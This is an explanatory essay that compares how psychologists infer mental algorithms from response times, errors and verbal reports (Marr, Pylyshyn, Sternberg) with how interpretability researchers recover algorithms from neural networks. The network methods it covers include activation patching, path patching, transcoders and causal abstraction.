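# Mechanistic interpretability as access to the algorithmic level of neural networks

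## What does it mean to say that a network and a person use the same algorithm?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal activity of trained neural networks to try to work out how they produce their outputs. A neural network consists of many connected units that each do simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are right, and nobody specifies the steps in between. Researchers can now describe some of what happens inside a network when it adds two numbers or completes a sentence, and they often call what they find an algorithm. Psychologists use the same word for what people do in their heads. A small sum is enough to show what would have to be true for a network and a person to use the same algorithm.

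An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, with the intermediate states it passes through, that turns an input into an output. Two people can compute the same function with different algorithms. To add 47 and 38, one person might work by columns. They add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. Another person might count up from 47, first in tens (57, 67, 77) and then in ones (78, 79 and so on to 85). They will get the same answer for every sum if neither person makes a mistake, but they pass through different intermediate states. Their mistakes also tend to differ. A column adder who forgets the carry gets 75, while a counter who loses track of the ones is more likely to get 84 or 86.

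### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard account of how such descriptions fit together. He explained it using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982).

A description at the computational level covers what a device does and why. The cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Only addition meets all these conditions. The column adder and the counter are identical at this level.

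A description at the algorithmic level specifies the representation a device uses for its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The two choices depend on each other. Column addition works well on Arabic numerals and badly on Roman ones. It also works in binary, but the steps differ. Adding 47 and 38 takes one carry in decimal and four in binary, where the sum is 101111 + 100110 = 1010101. Someone who says that a computer and a schoolchild both "add the columns and carry" describes their shared procedure but omits the fact that they represent the numbers differently.

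Marr's implementation level covers how an algorithm is physically realised, for example in transistors, gears or nerve cells. He argued that one algorithm can run on very different machinery. He wrote that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, though the two have no parts in common.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that an algorithmic description picks out a pattern of organisation that gives the same result in mechanisms built from different parts. A full inventory of one mechanism's parts would not supply this pattern, so the algorithmic level is not just a less detailed description of the hardware. A network and a brain could share an algorithm in the sense that both have the same pattern of organisation. Marr's scheme allows for this, but it gives no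 test for when two systems do share an algorithm.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn tried to provide a test by distinguishing weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, as the column adder, the counter and a pocket calculator do for 47 + 38. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) explains that strongly equivalent systems must compute the same function, by the same algorithm, on the same functional architecture. Dawson's warning example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that fitted users' sentences into templates. Some users took it for a human conversation partner, but its replies alone could not have shown whether it worked the way a human listener does.

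A system's functional architecture is the set of basic operations it can perform without further cognitive steps. Pylyshyn compared a description of it to the manual for a programming language. The architecture is more abstract than the hardware. In his class notes *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn gives the example of a calculator whose last digit is sometimes off by one. The size of its storage registers may explain the error, and calculators with quite different electronics can have registers of the same size.

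Comparing algorithms requires considering architecture because, as Pylyshyn (1984) writes in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, "every algorithm implicitly presumes some functional architecture". For example, adding 47 and 38 by the column method includes the step "7 and 8 make 15". An adult who remembers that fact does this in one step, but a child who doesn't may need a smaller procedure, counting eight up from seven. Their methods look the same on paper, but whether they are the same algorithm depends on what each person can do without taking further steps. In the extreme case, a system could store "47 + 38 = 85" as a single fact and would not need to carry at all.

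Pylyshyn's own example compares two kinds of machine. Some machines can fetch a stored item directly by its name, so the number of steps hardly depends on how many items they store. A Turing machine, which keeps everything on one long tape, can imitate each of those steps, but the number of steps grows as the square of the number of items. Pylyshyn concluded that the Turing machine imitates a machine that runs the look-up algorithm, but does not run the algorithm itself. His evidence was that the two machines have different complexity profiles, meaning that their use of time, steps or memory varies differently with properties of the input. The two methods of addition also differ in this way. Counting up from 47 in tens and ones takes eleven steps to add 38 and three to add 21, while the column method handles two columns in both cases.

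Pylyshyn admitted that he had no set of necessary and sufficient conditions for an operation to count as basic. Evidence of an intermediate state inside an operation shows that it is not basic, but failure to find one proves little, since a better experiment might. He also worried about regularities that come from neither the algorithm nor the architecture. His class notes describe a box that emits electrical pulses, in which one pattern nearly always comes before another except in a particular context. This happens because the box is sending English in Morse code, and English has a spelling rule about *i* before *e*. If the box sent German instead, the pattern would disappear with no change to the wiring. People wrote most of the text used to train language models, so a human-looking regularity in a model's output could also come from the text and be very weak evidence about the mechanism.

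Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, think Pylyshyn's standard is the wrong one for AI. A brain and a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) do not share an architecture, so by his definition no transformer could be strongly equivalent to a person, whatever algorithm it used. They rename his standard "hard equivalence" and reserve "strong" for a match on seven features of a process, including producing attempts and revising them. They are right about the architecture, but their replacement is by their own account coarser than the algorithmic level, and it is hard to see how it would distinguish the column adder from the counter. A smaller change to Pylyshyn's standard seems better. Researchers could first agree on what counts as one step, such as adding two digits, and then ask whether both systems go through the same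 intermediate states in the same order. Such a match would fall short of strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense, but to claim one is still to make a claim about algorithms, which evidence could refute.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. Some models take in 47 as one token and others as two, which is already a choice of representation in Marr's sense.

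For every token in its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and it updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer typically contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For a given token it computes how much to draw from that token and from each earlier one, and it outputs a mixture of what they hold. The MLP works on one position at a time and passes its list through a wide row of simple units, or neurons. In the usual design neither part overwrites the list; each adds its output to what is already there. If x is the list at one position, then, leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

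x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs at that position)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ on to the next layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Later parts of the network read what earlier parts have added to it, so an intermediate result such as a carry, if the network computes one, will normally have to appear there. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

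A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and yields one token. A standard transformer that answers 47 + 38 directly, with the single token "85", therefore uses the same number of layers as it does for 2 + 2. If it writes out its working first, it runs another forward pass for each token it writes.

Researchers look inside a network for features and circuits. The network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, and a feature is a pattern or direction in those activations that stands for something identifiable, such as "the second number ends in 8". A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

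### Why reading the weights is not enough

A network's weights are the connection strengths set by training. Anyone who has them can run the network and record every number it computes, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers know the physical substrate of these models very well, but that an automatic procedure tuned their billions of parameters without documenting what they do.

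A single unit might add its two inputs and switch on when the total exceeds 9.5. If the inputs are the last digits of two numbers, the unit detects a carry: it stays off for 4 and 3 and switches on for 7 and 8. If the inputs are the numbers of adults and children in a restaurant booking, it detects a party of ten or more. The weights are the same in both cases. At the algorithmic level, what the unit computes depends on what its inputs represent, and that depends on everything before it in the network.

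Real networks make this much harder. A unit may have thousands of inputs and often responds to several unrelated things, while a single feature may be spread across many units. The table also contains the weights for every task the network performs, with nothing to mark the ones that matter for addition. Many different tables can also describe the same computation, because reordering an MLP's neurons along with their connections moves nearly every entry without changing what the network computes.

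Marr observed that someone who records from single elements of an ordinary computer is unlikely to discover what any of them is for. He thought it easier to start from the problem that the system solves. Arithmetic is an attractive test case partly because we already know which function is being computed.

A complete list of the network's multiplications and additions would be accurate but unhelpful. Pylyshyn quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of computer models of thought, who remarked that when an analysis of human problem-solving is too fine-grained, each small choice looks capricious because the reason for it lies in a larger plan. Similarly, explaining how a network adds requires identifying units larger than the individual operations.

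### Three questions

Researchers try to find those units by tracing circuits and intervening on them. They disagree about what kind of description a circuit provides, and so about whether finding one gives an algorithm. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places the strength of mechanistic interpretability at Marr's implementation level, in showing how particular weights and activations realise a function, and treats the algorithmic level as one where it meets other methods. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the product as an algorithm that people can read. It also cautions that a network can fit a proposed algorithm without running it. A part that becomes active whenever the last digits add up to ten or more looks like a carry, but it could be a by-product that nothing later in the network uses.

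Good performance on a task does not show that a network uses the same algorithm as a person. A model may solve the task with different representations and another search strategy, as *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out. Linguists have raised the same doubt about sentence processing. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models, reports Resnik's worry that parallels in behaviour may never connect to a plausible account of what the brain does in real time. There is also some evidence that models work differently from people. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude from the interpretability literature that models depart from human cognition by running varied mechanisms in parallel. A network that adds this way might match neither a person who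 adds column by column nor one who counts.

Since the 1960s psychologists have inferred mental algorithms largely from complexity profiles, which show how the time a person takes to answer changes with the problem. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks now show many of the behaviours that researchers had taken as evidence for symbolic algorithms in people, which undermines that evidence. Circuits offer a more direct view of the steps than behaviour does, but only for the network. Comparing the network with a person also requires a human algorithm, and much of what psychologists know about human algorithms came from timing people, so the comparison would still depend partly on complexity profiles.

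## How do psychologists infer an algorithm from response times?

In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders measured how quickly people pressed a key when they felt a mild shock to the foot. He then gave the shock to either foot, with a different key for each, and people took longer. Donders subtracted the first time from the second and treated the difference as the time it took to decide which foot had been shocked. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* explains that the subtraction works only if each stage of processing starts after the last one has finished, and if adding a decision does not change the other stages. Critics doubted both assumptions, and the method fell out of favour.

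Psychologists revived it in the 1960s in a different form. They kept the stages the same, varied how much work one stage had to do, and measured how response time grew. For example, as the second number in a sum gets larger, someone who counts up should slow down more than someone who adds by columns.

### What has to match

Pylyshyn turned this practice into a criterion, complexity equivalence, in *Constraining Functional Architecture*. Two programs are complexity equivalent if they compute the same function and have the same complexity profile, meaning that the number of steps they need varies in the same way with the input's length and its other properties. If one program needs more steps for input A than for input B, and the other needs the same number for both, they are not complexity equivalent.

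A numerical example illustrates his comparison of a Turing machine with a machine that fetches stored items by name. Suppose the second machine takes five steps to look up an entry in a table of any size, while the Turing machine takes 100 steps when the table has ten entries. The number of steps the Turing machine takes grows as the square of the number of entries, so it will take 10,000 steps for a hundred entries and a million for a thousand.

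The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on what counts as a step. If an engineer described each of the five steps as ten smaller ones, the count would rise from 5 to 50 but would still be the same for every size of table. Recounting the Turing machine's steps in the same way would change 100 and 10,000 to 1,000 and 100,000, which is still a hundredfold increase. More generally, if S(x) is the number of steps for input x, then a + b·S(x) describes the same profile for any fixed a and any positive b. Only the form of the function matters, so psychologists can compare a person with a machine that runs a million times faster.

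Pylyshyn allows a theorist to treat several steps as one operation only if together they use the same amount of computation for every input. Remembering that 7 and 8 make 15 can therefore be one operation, but counting up eight from seven can't, because the number of counts depends on the second digit. Without this condition the criterion would be useless, since a theorist could call "solve the problem" a basic operation and every program would take one step.

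A match in complexity is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. Suppose two programs check whether a digit is in a list, one from left to right and the other from right to left, and both always continue to the end. Each makes six comparisons for a list of six digits, so their complexity profiles are identical even though they pass through their intermediate states in opposite orders. A mismatch can therefore refute the claim that two systems use the same algorithm, but a match does not prove it.

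Psychologists can't count a person's mental steps directly, so they use response time as an index of them. Pylyshyn stresses that this requires an extra hypothesis, that more steps take more time. This hypothesis can be false. For example, a computer may be slow on one occasion because its disk drive's arm had further to travel, which has nothing to do with the algorithm. Similarly, people who imagine folding a piece of paper may take as long as they believe real folding would take, in which case their times reflect what they know about paper. Pylyshyn defends the hypothesis on the grounds that conclusions from response times have often agreed with conclusions from other methods.

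### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) applied this reasoning to memory for short lists. On each trial, eight students saw between one and six digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't, then tried to recall the list in order. Each student did 144 test trials after some practice. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so their answers alone revealed almost nothing about how they reached them.

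Their response times were more informative. The mean rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit in the list, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the means. For a list of s digits, the response time in milliseconds was roughly

397 + 38s

Sternberg took the 38 milliseconds to be the time for one comparison between the test digit and a digit in memory. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. If people had compared the test digit with the whole list at once, with all the comparisons ending together, the line would have been flat. He concluded that people compare the digits one at a time.

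He also inferred when people stop scanning. To answer "no", a person has to check all s digits. A person who stops on finding a match needs between one and s comparisons to answer "yes", and (s + 1)/2 on average. Response times for "yes" should then rise only half as steeply as for "no", by about 19 milliseconds per digit. With six digits in the list, "yes" would take about 530 milliseconds and "no" about 625. But for lists of two to six digits, Sternberg found that the slopes for "yes" and "no" differed by only 3.1 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.2. He concluded that people scan the whole list even after they have found the digit. He pointed out that this could be quicker than stopping early, because checking for a match might itself be slow, and a person who scans the whole list can check once at the end instead of after every comparison.

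In a second experiment, six people kept the same set of one, two or four digits for a long run of trials. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds, so familiarity with the set did not make the scan faster.

The two regularities have held up across many materials, including letters, colours and words, according to *Effect of a simple experimental control* (2008). The paper also notes that most later studies dropped the requirement to recall the list at the end of each trial. That change seems to matter a good deal, because *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) found exhaustive search only when participants had to recall the list, and then only in some of them. Other participants stopped at a match, or answered in a way that fits a parallel search with limited resources.

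Averages can hide such differences. If one of Sternberg's eight students had stopped at each match, the average slope for "yes" would have dropped by about 2.4 milliseconds per digit, which is less than the standard error of his comparison. His result rules out that everyone stopped early, but it does not show that all eight used the same algorithm, let alone that people in general do.

### Parallel processes that look serial

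Sternberg knew that a parallel process could also produce rising response times. Suppose that all the comparisons start together, that their durations vary independently, and that the person responds when the slowest has finished. The slowest of six will tend to take longer than the slowest of two. But each extra digit should then matter less than the one before. If the durations follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the expected time for the slowest of s comparisons is

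m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

so the second digit adds m/2 and the sixth only m/6. Sternberg's students slowed by about the same amount for every digit. He also calculated an upper limit on the increase that any parallel process with independent comparison times could produce, and the observed increase was above it.

The limit does not apply if the comparisons share a fixed amount of processing capacity. Suppose s comparisons start together, each with a 1/s share of the capacity, and whenever one finishes, the others divide its share. The total rate of work never changes, so on average one comparison finishes every 38 milliseconds and all s take 38 × s milliseconds, which gives Sternberg's line. If the person waits for all the comparisons before responding, "yes" and "no" also have equal slopes. If the durations are exponentially distributed, even the spread of response times is the same as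 for a serial scan.

The psychologist James Townsend developed this kind of objection in the years after Sternberg's experiment. But Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argues that experimenters can tell serial and parallel processes apart, even though the two look the same in some cases. To do so, experimenters need more evidence than a straight line.

In 1978 another psychologist, John Anderson, argued more generally that we cannot tell from behaviour alone what form a mental representation takes. Behaviour depends on both a representation and the process that uses it, so a theorist can make up for a change in one by changing the other. For example, a person who stored a list backwards and read it from the far end would behave exactly like someone who stored it forwards.

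In his chapter, Pylyshyn replies to both Townsend and Anderson by arguing that different kinds of behaviour play different roles in a theory. A model of a task has to produce the same answers as people, while people's response times are evidence about how they reach those answers. Linguists make a similar division when they use speakers' judgements about sentences as evidence for the structure of those sentences. This is a good reply to the claim that psychology can never get beyond weak equivalence, because two models that give the same answers may need different numbers of steps. But it doesn't help rule out the capacity-sharing model, which also matches the response times.

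Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, also replies to Anderson that fitting one set of data is a poor reason to accept a theory. Someone could still defend a flat earth by adjusting the laws of physics, but would have to keep adjusting them as new observations came in. Likewise, a trade-off between representation and process that accounts for one result is ad hoc unless it also accounts for other results.

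The same article tests whether people rotate whole mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found in 1971 that the time people took to compare two figures increased linearly with the angle between them. They inferred that people rotate a mental image of one figure until it lines up with the other. Pylyshyn asked participants to rotate a figure mentally and then judge whether a second figure was part of it. If people rotate the whole image before comparing, a harder comparison should add the same time at every angle, so the slope of response time against angle should not change. Instead, the slope depended on the comparison, and "rotation" was faster when the second figure was a natural part of the first. Pylyshyn concluded that people work through the figure piece by piece. A defender of whole-image rotation could add some process that slows the image down for awkward parts,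 but would have to justify adding it.

This is a fair answer to Anderson, but it works less well against Townsend. His assumption of a shared, fixed capacity is simple, needs no adjustment for each new result, and is at least as natural as an exhaustive scan. Mean response times from Sternberg's task alone do not favor either the serial or the capacity-sharing model.

### Mistakes

Errors can distinguish between algorithms when response times don't. In the late 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction that treats many wrong answers as the result of correctly following a faulty procedure. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column will answer 35 instead of 25 for 62 − 37. A child who borrows a ten for the ones column but forgets to take it away from the tens will give the same wrong answer. The problem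 62 − 38 distinguishes the two procedures, because the first gives 36 and the second gives 34.

*Constraining Functional Architecture* uses BUGGY to show how much detail errors can reveal. Brown, Burton and later collaborators used neither response times nor spoken reports, yet they had to posit many small rules and subprocesses to explain mistakes that had looked random and silly. Pylyshyn adds that the inference from errors to procedures is longer and more indirect than with other methods. The method also requires people to make mistakes, and Sternberg's students made very few.

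Errors can also be evidence about representation. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* reports that people who have just read a list of words tend to confuse words that sound alike, which suggests that they hold the list in memory as sounds. Response times in Sternberg's experiment don't indicate this, because a scan through sounds and a scan through pictures could have the same slope.

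In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller doubts that errors can decide between algorithms, because a wrong answer is still an output. Rival theories that are weakly equivalent to a person must reproduce the person's mistakes as well as the correct answers, so no mistake can favour one theory over another. This conclusion depends on his assumption that the rivals are weakly equivalent to the person. When he presented the argument, a psychologist told him that real theories are seldom so well matched. Buller agreed, but said that he was interested in the logic of confirmation. For a working psychologist with two theories of subtraction that predict different mistakes, errors are good evidence.

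### Thinking aloud

A more direct method is to ask people to think aloud as they solve a problem. Newell and Simon developed this into protocol analysis. They broke a person's spoken report into a series of states and looked for the smallest set of operations that would explain the most moves from one state to the next. Researchers have combined such reports with recordings of hand and eye movements.

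People's reports are not always accurate, though. Buller describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) in which participants often failed to mention things that had demonstrably influenced their responses. People who had only read a description of the experiments gave the same explanations as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had been offering plausible theories about themselves rather than observing their own thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) replied that this doesn't apply to deliberate thinking that a person pays attention to and reports as it happens.

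Even an accurate report may be too coarse. Someone who adds 47 and 38 and says "I carried the one" gives good evidence of using columns but doesn't say whether they remembered that 7 + 8 is 15 or counted up to it. Sternberg's participants reported silently rehearsing the digits. The scan he inferred runs at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as silent speech, so they were probably describing a different process.

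Buller trusts response times only for automatic processes, because distraction, tiredness and nerves make the timing of deliberate thought very variable. Spoken reports are better suited to deliberate tasks such as long division than to automatic ones such as a memory scan, so it is hard to use one method to check the other on the same task.

### Does the inference depend on the brain?

Buller's main argument concerns the hypothesis that more steps take more time. Suppose that people take more steps to solve problem P than problem Q according to theory A, but more steps for Q according to theory B. If experimenters find that people take longer to solve P, this seems to support A, but a defender of B can say that the more numerous steps for Q ran on faster brain processes.

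Buller argues that whether this defence works depends on how computational states relate to brain states. According to token physicalism, every computational state is some brain state, but the same type of computational state can be different types of brain state at different times. Comparing two digits might then be fast on one occasion and slow on the next, so the response times don't rule out theory B. According to type physicalism, each type of computational state corresponds to one type of brain state, at least within a species. In that case, if solving P involves every step that solving Q does, plus others, P must take longer, and the response times favour theory A. Many cognitive scientists have accepted token physicalism and also thought that they could discover mental algorithms without studying the brain. Buller concludes that they can't rely on response times and keep both views.

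One objection is that experimenters repeat their measurements. If P takes longer for every person on every occasion, it would be a coincidence if Q had the faster brain processes each time. Buller accepts that this would be improbable, but replies that such regularity must have a cause and that token physicalism gives no reason to expect it.

He is right that the regularity needs an explanation, but the inference requires only that each basic operation take about the same time whenever it occurs, which is less than he claims. Physically different events can take the same time. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch can both tick once a second, though they have little in common inside. According to *Constraining Functional Architecture*, elementary mental operations may turn out to have constant durations, and psychologists could then use that fact without knowing what kind of brain event was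 involved. Sternberg's straight line is some evidence that the durations are constant, because if the operations' speeds varied freely, they would have to balance out at every list length in both of his experiments to produce the same line.

Buller also argues, more convincingly, that type physicalism is not enough by itself. If P and Q involve entirely different steps, the problem with more steps may still be quicker to solve, because each of its steps may be shorter. For example, if someone remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 but works out 47 + 38 by columns, we can't tell from the two response times which answer needed more steps unless we know how long a retrieval and a column step take. Buller proposes matching each type of operation with a type of brain state whose duration is known. This problem matters less in Sternberg's task, because scanning six digits uses the same operation as scanning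 five, repeated once more. Psychologists can do something similar with addition by giving the same person 47 + 21, 47 + 38 and 47 + 49, and checking whether the time grows with the number of counts.

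## How is an algorithm read out of a network?

Researchers who have a network's weights can replace an intermediate state during a forward pass, let the network carry on, and see what it outputs. Most methods for recovering an algorithm rely on such interventions. Sternberg had no equivalent, because he could change the digits his students had to remember but could not alter a single comparison while they scanned their memory.

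Researchers work in five steps: they choose a behaviour and a contrast, locate the parts of the network that matter, work out what those parts represent, propose an algorithm, and test it with further interventions. If a test fails, they often return to an earlier step.

### Choosing a behaviour and a contrast

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "After John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model assigns a higher probability to the recipient's name (here "Mary") than to the giver's.

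Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's and got 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

They also made a corrupted version of each sentence, with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that neither of the first two names was the right answer. The choice of comparison prompt determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" can reveal where the model handles the landmark, and comparing it with an Italian translation can reveal where it handles the language. Neither comparison will reveal a part that does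 the same thing on both prompts.

### Locating the parts that matter

Activation patching takes two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, explains:

1. Run the network on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a destination prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and note its answer.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one MLP at the last token, with the saved one.

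If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Researchers repeat the third pass for each layer and position to map where the network carries this information.

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the right answer depends on the activation it replaces. Suppose part C gives the right answer only when parts A and B both send it the right signal. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A alone fixes the answer, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it.

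Redundancy of the second kind occurs in real networks. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Someone who ran only this experiment would have concluded that the three heads hardly mattered.

An ordinary patch also changes everything later in the network, so it can't show whether A affects the output directly or by way of B. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. To measure how a head A directly affects a later receiver R, they do the following:

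1. Run the clean and corrupted sentences and save all activations.
2. Run the clean sentence with A's output taken from the corrupted run, and hold every other attention head at its clean output.
3. Save the input that R would receive in this run.
4. Run the clean sentence once more, replace only R's input with the saved one, and let everything after R respond.

The fall in the logit difference measures the effect A has on R directly, without passing through any other head. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence where those heads attend, and so on, until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

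### Working out what the parts represent

Getting from a list of heads to an algorithm requires working out what each head does. Wang and colleagues checked which tokens the three name-copying heads draw on, and found that they draw mostly on the right name. They then calculated what each head would output if it drew on only a single name. That name was among the output's top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

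A common shortcut is to use a probe, a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a sum needs a carry. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it.

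Whole heads and MLPs often do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit built from them may be too coarse to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) instead builds circuits from features, which it finds with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to replace an MLP by producing the same output from the same input. It has far more units than the MLP, but training penalises it for using many at once. Because few units are active on any token, each unit, or feature, is more likely to stand for something identifiable, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

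Replacing every MLP with transcoder features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fill this gap by adding error nodes, which correct whatever the transcoders got wrong. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each token) at their values in the original model. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly, but only because of the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

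They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features, input tokens and error nodes contribute to one output token. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the contributions add up. If two features contribute 3 and 1.5 to a third and an error node contributes −0.5, the third feature's total input is 4. A full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes it ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand. In one example graph, before this pruning, paths starting from the input tokens carried 61% of the influence on the output, and error nodes accounted for the rest.

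The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check it against the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They suppressed this group in the original model and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

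### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

Researchers can make such a test precise by applying the same swap to the network and to the proposed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b at some location L.

Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. We then run it on (4, 5, 6), save the state at L, and put that state into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds a + b, it now holds 9, so the network should add the original c, which is 3, and output 12.

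An output of 12 would be weaker evidence than it looks. If L held b + c, the swap would put in 11, and adding the original a would also give 12. The hypothesis that L holds a + c makes the same prediction, because each number in the second input is exactly three more than its counterpart in the first. A different second input, (7, 1, 5), separates the hypotheses:

| What L holds | Output after swapping from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swapping from (7, 1, 5) |
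|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 7 |
| a + c | 12 | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |
| a alone | 9 | 12 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The formal definition therefore covers all pairs of inputs. Let N be the network and H the proposed algorithm. Write N(x; L ← y) for the network's output on input x when L is in the state it would have on input y, and H(x; V ← y) for the algorithm's output when its variable V has the value it would have on y. L plays the role of V if

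N(x; L ← y) = H(x; V ← y) for all x and y.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on all its variables match in this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition using two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

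τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run gives the final values of all the variables. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

Real networks rarely match the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each match as evidence for the algorithm.

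Even perfect accuracy for a + b doesn't establish whether L holds the sum or holds a and b separately for the network to add later. Swapping everything in L gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers can try to swap a without b.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, did this at each layer of a GPT-2 small they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. A value may be spread over many neurons, so they searched for combinations of neurons that carried it and swapped only those. Up to layer 4 they could swap each number separately, so the network had not yet merged them. By layer 11 they could swap only the total. Between those layers, they predicted the results of swaps best by assuming that the network adds the first two numbers first, but some predictions were still wrong. The network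 seems to hold different quantities for different inputs at the same layer, so no single order of addition describes it fully.

The search for combinations of neurons has to be restricted because an unrestricted search can match almost any network to any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

### Scoring a circuit

Interchange interventions test an algorithm. Researchers also test whether they have found the right parts of the network by removing some and measuring what is left. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, F the average logit difference, and C \ K the circuit with a set of parts K removed.

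A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model when everything outside it is disabled. The score is |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap in performance between the model M and the circuit C, and smaller is better. In "Interpretability in the Wild", the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

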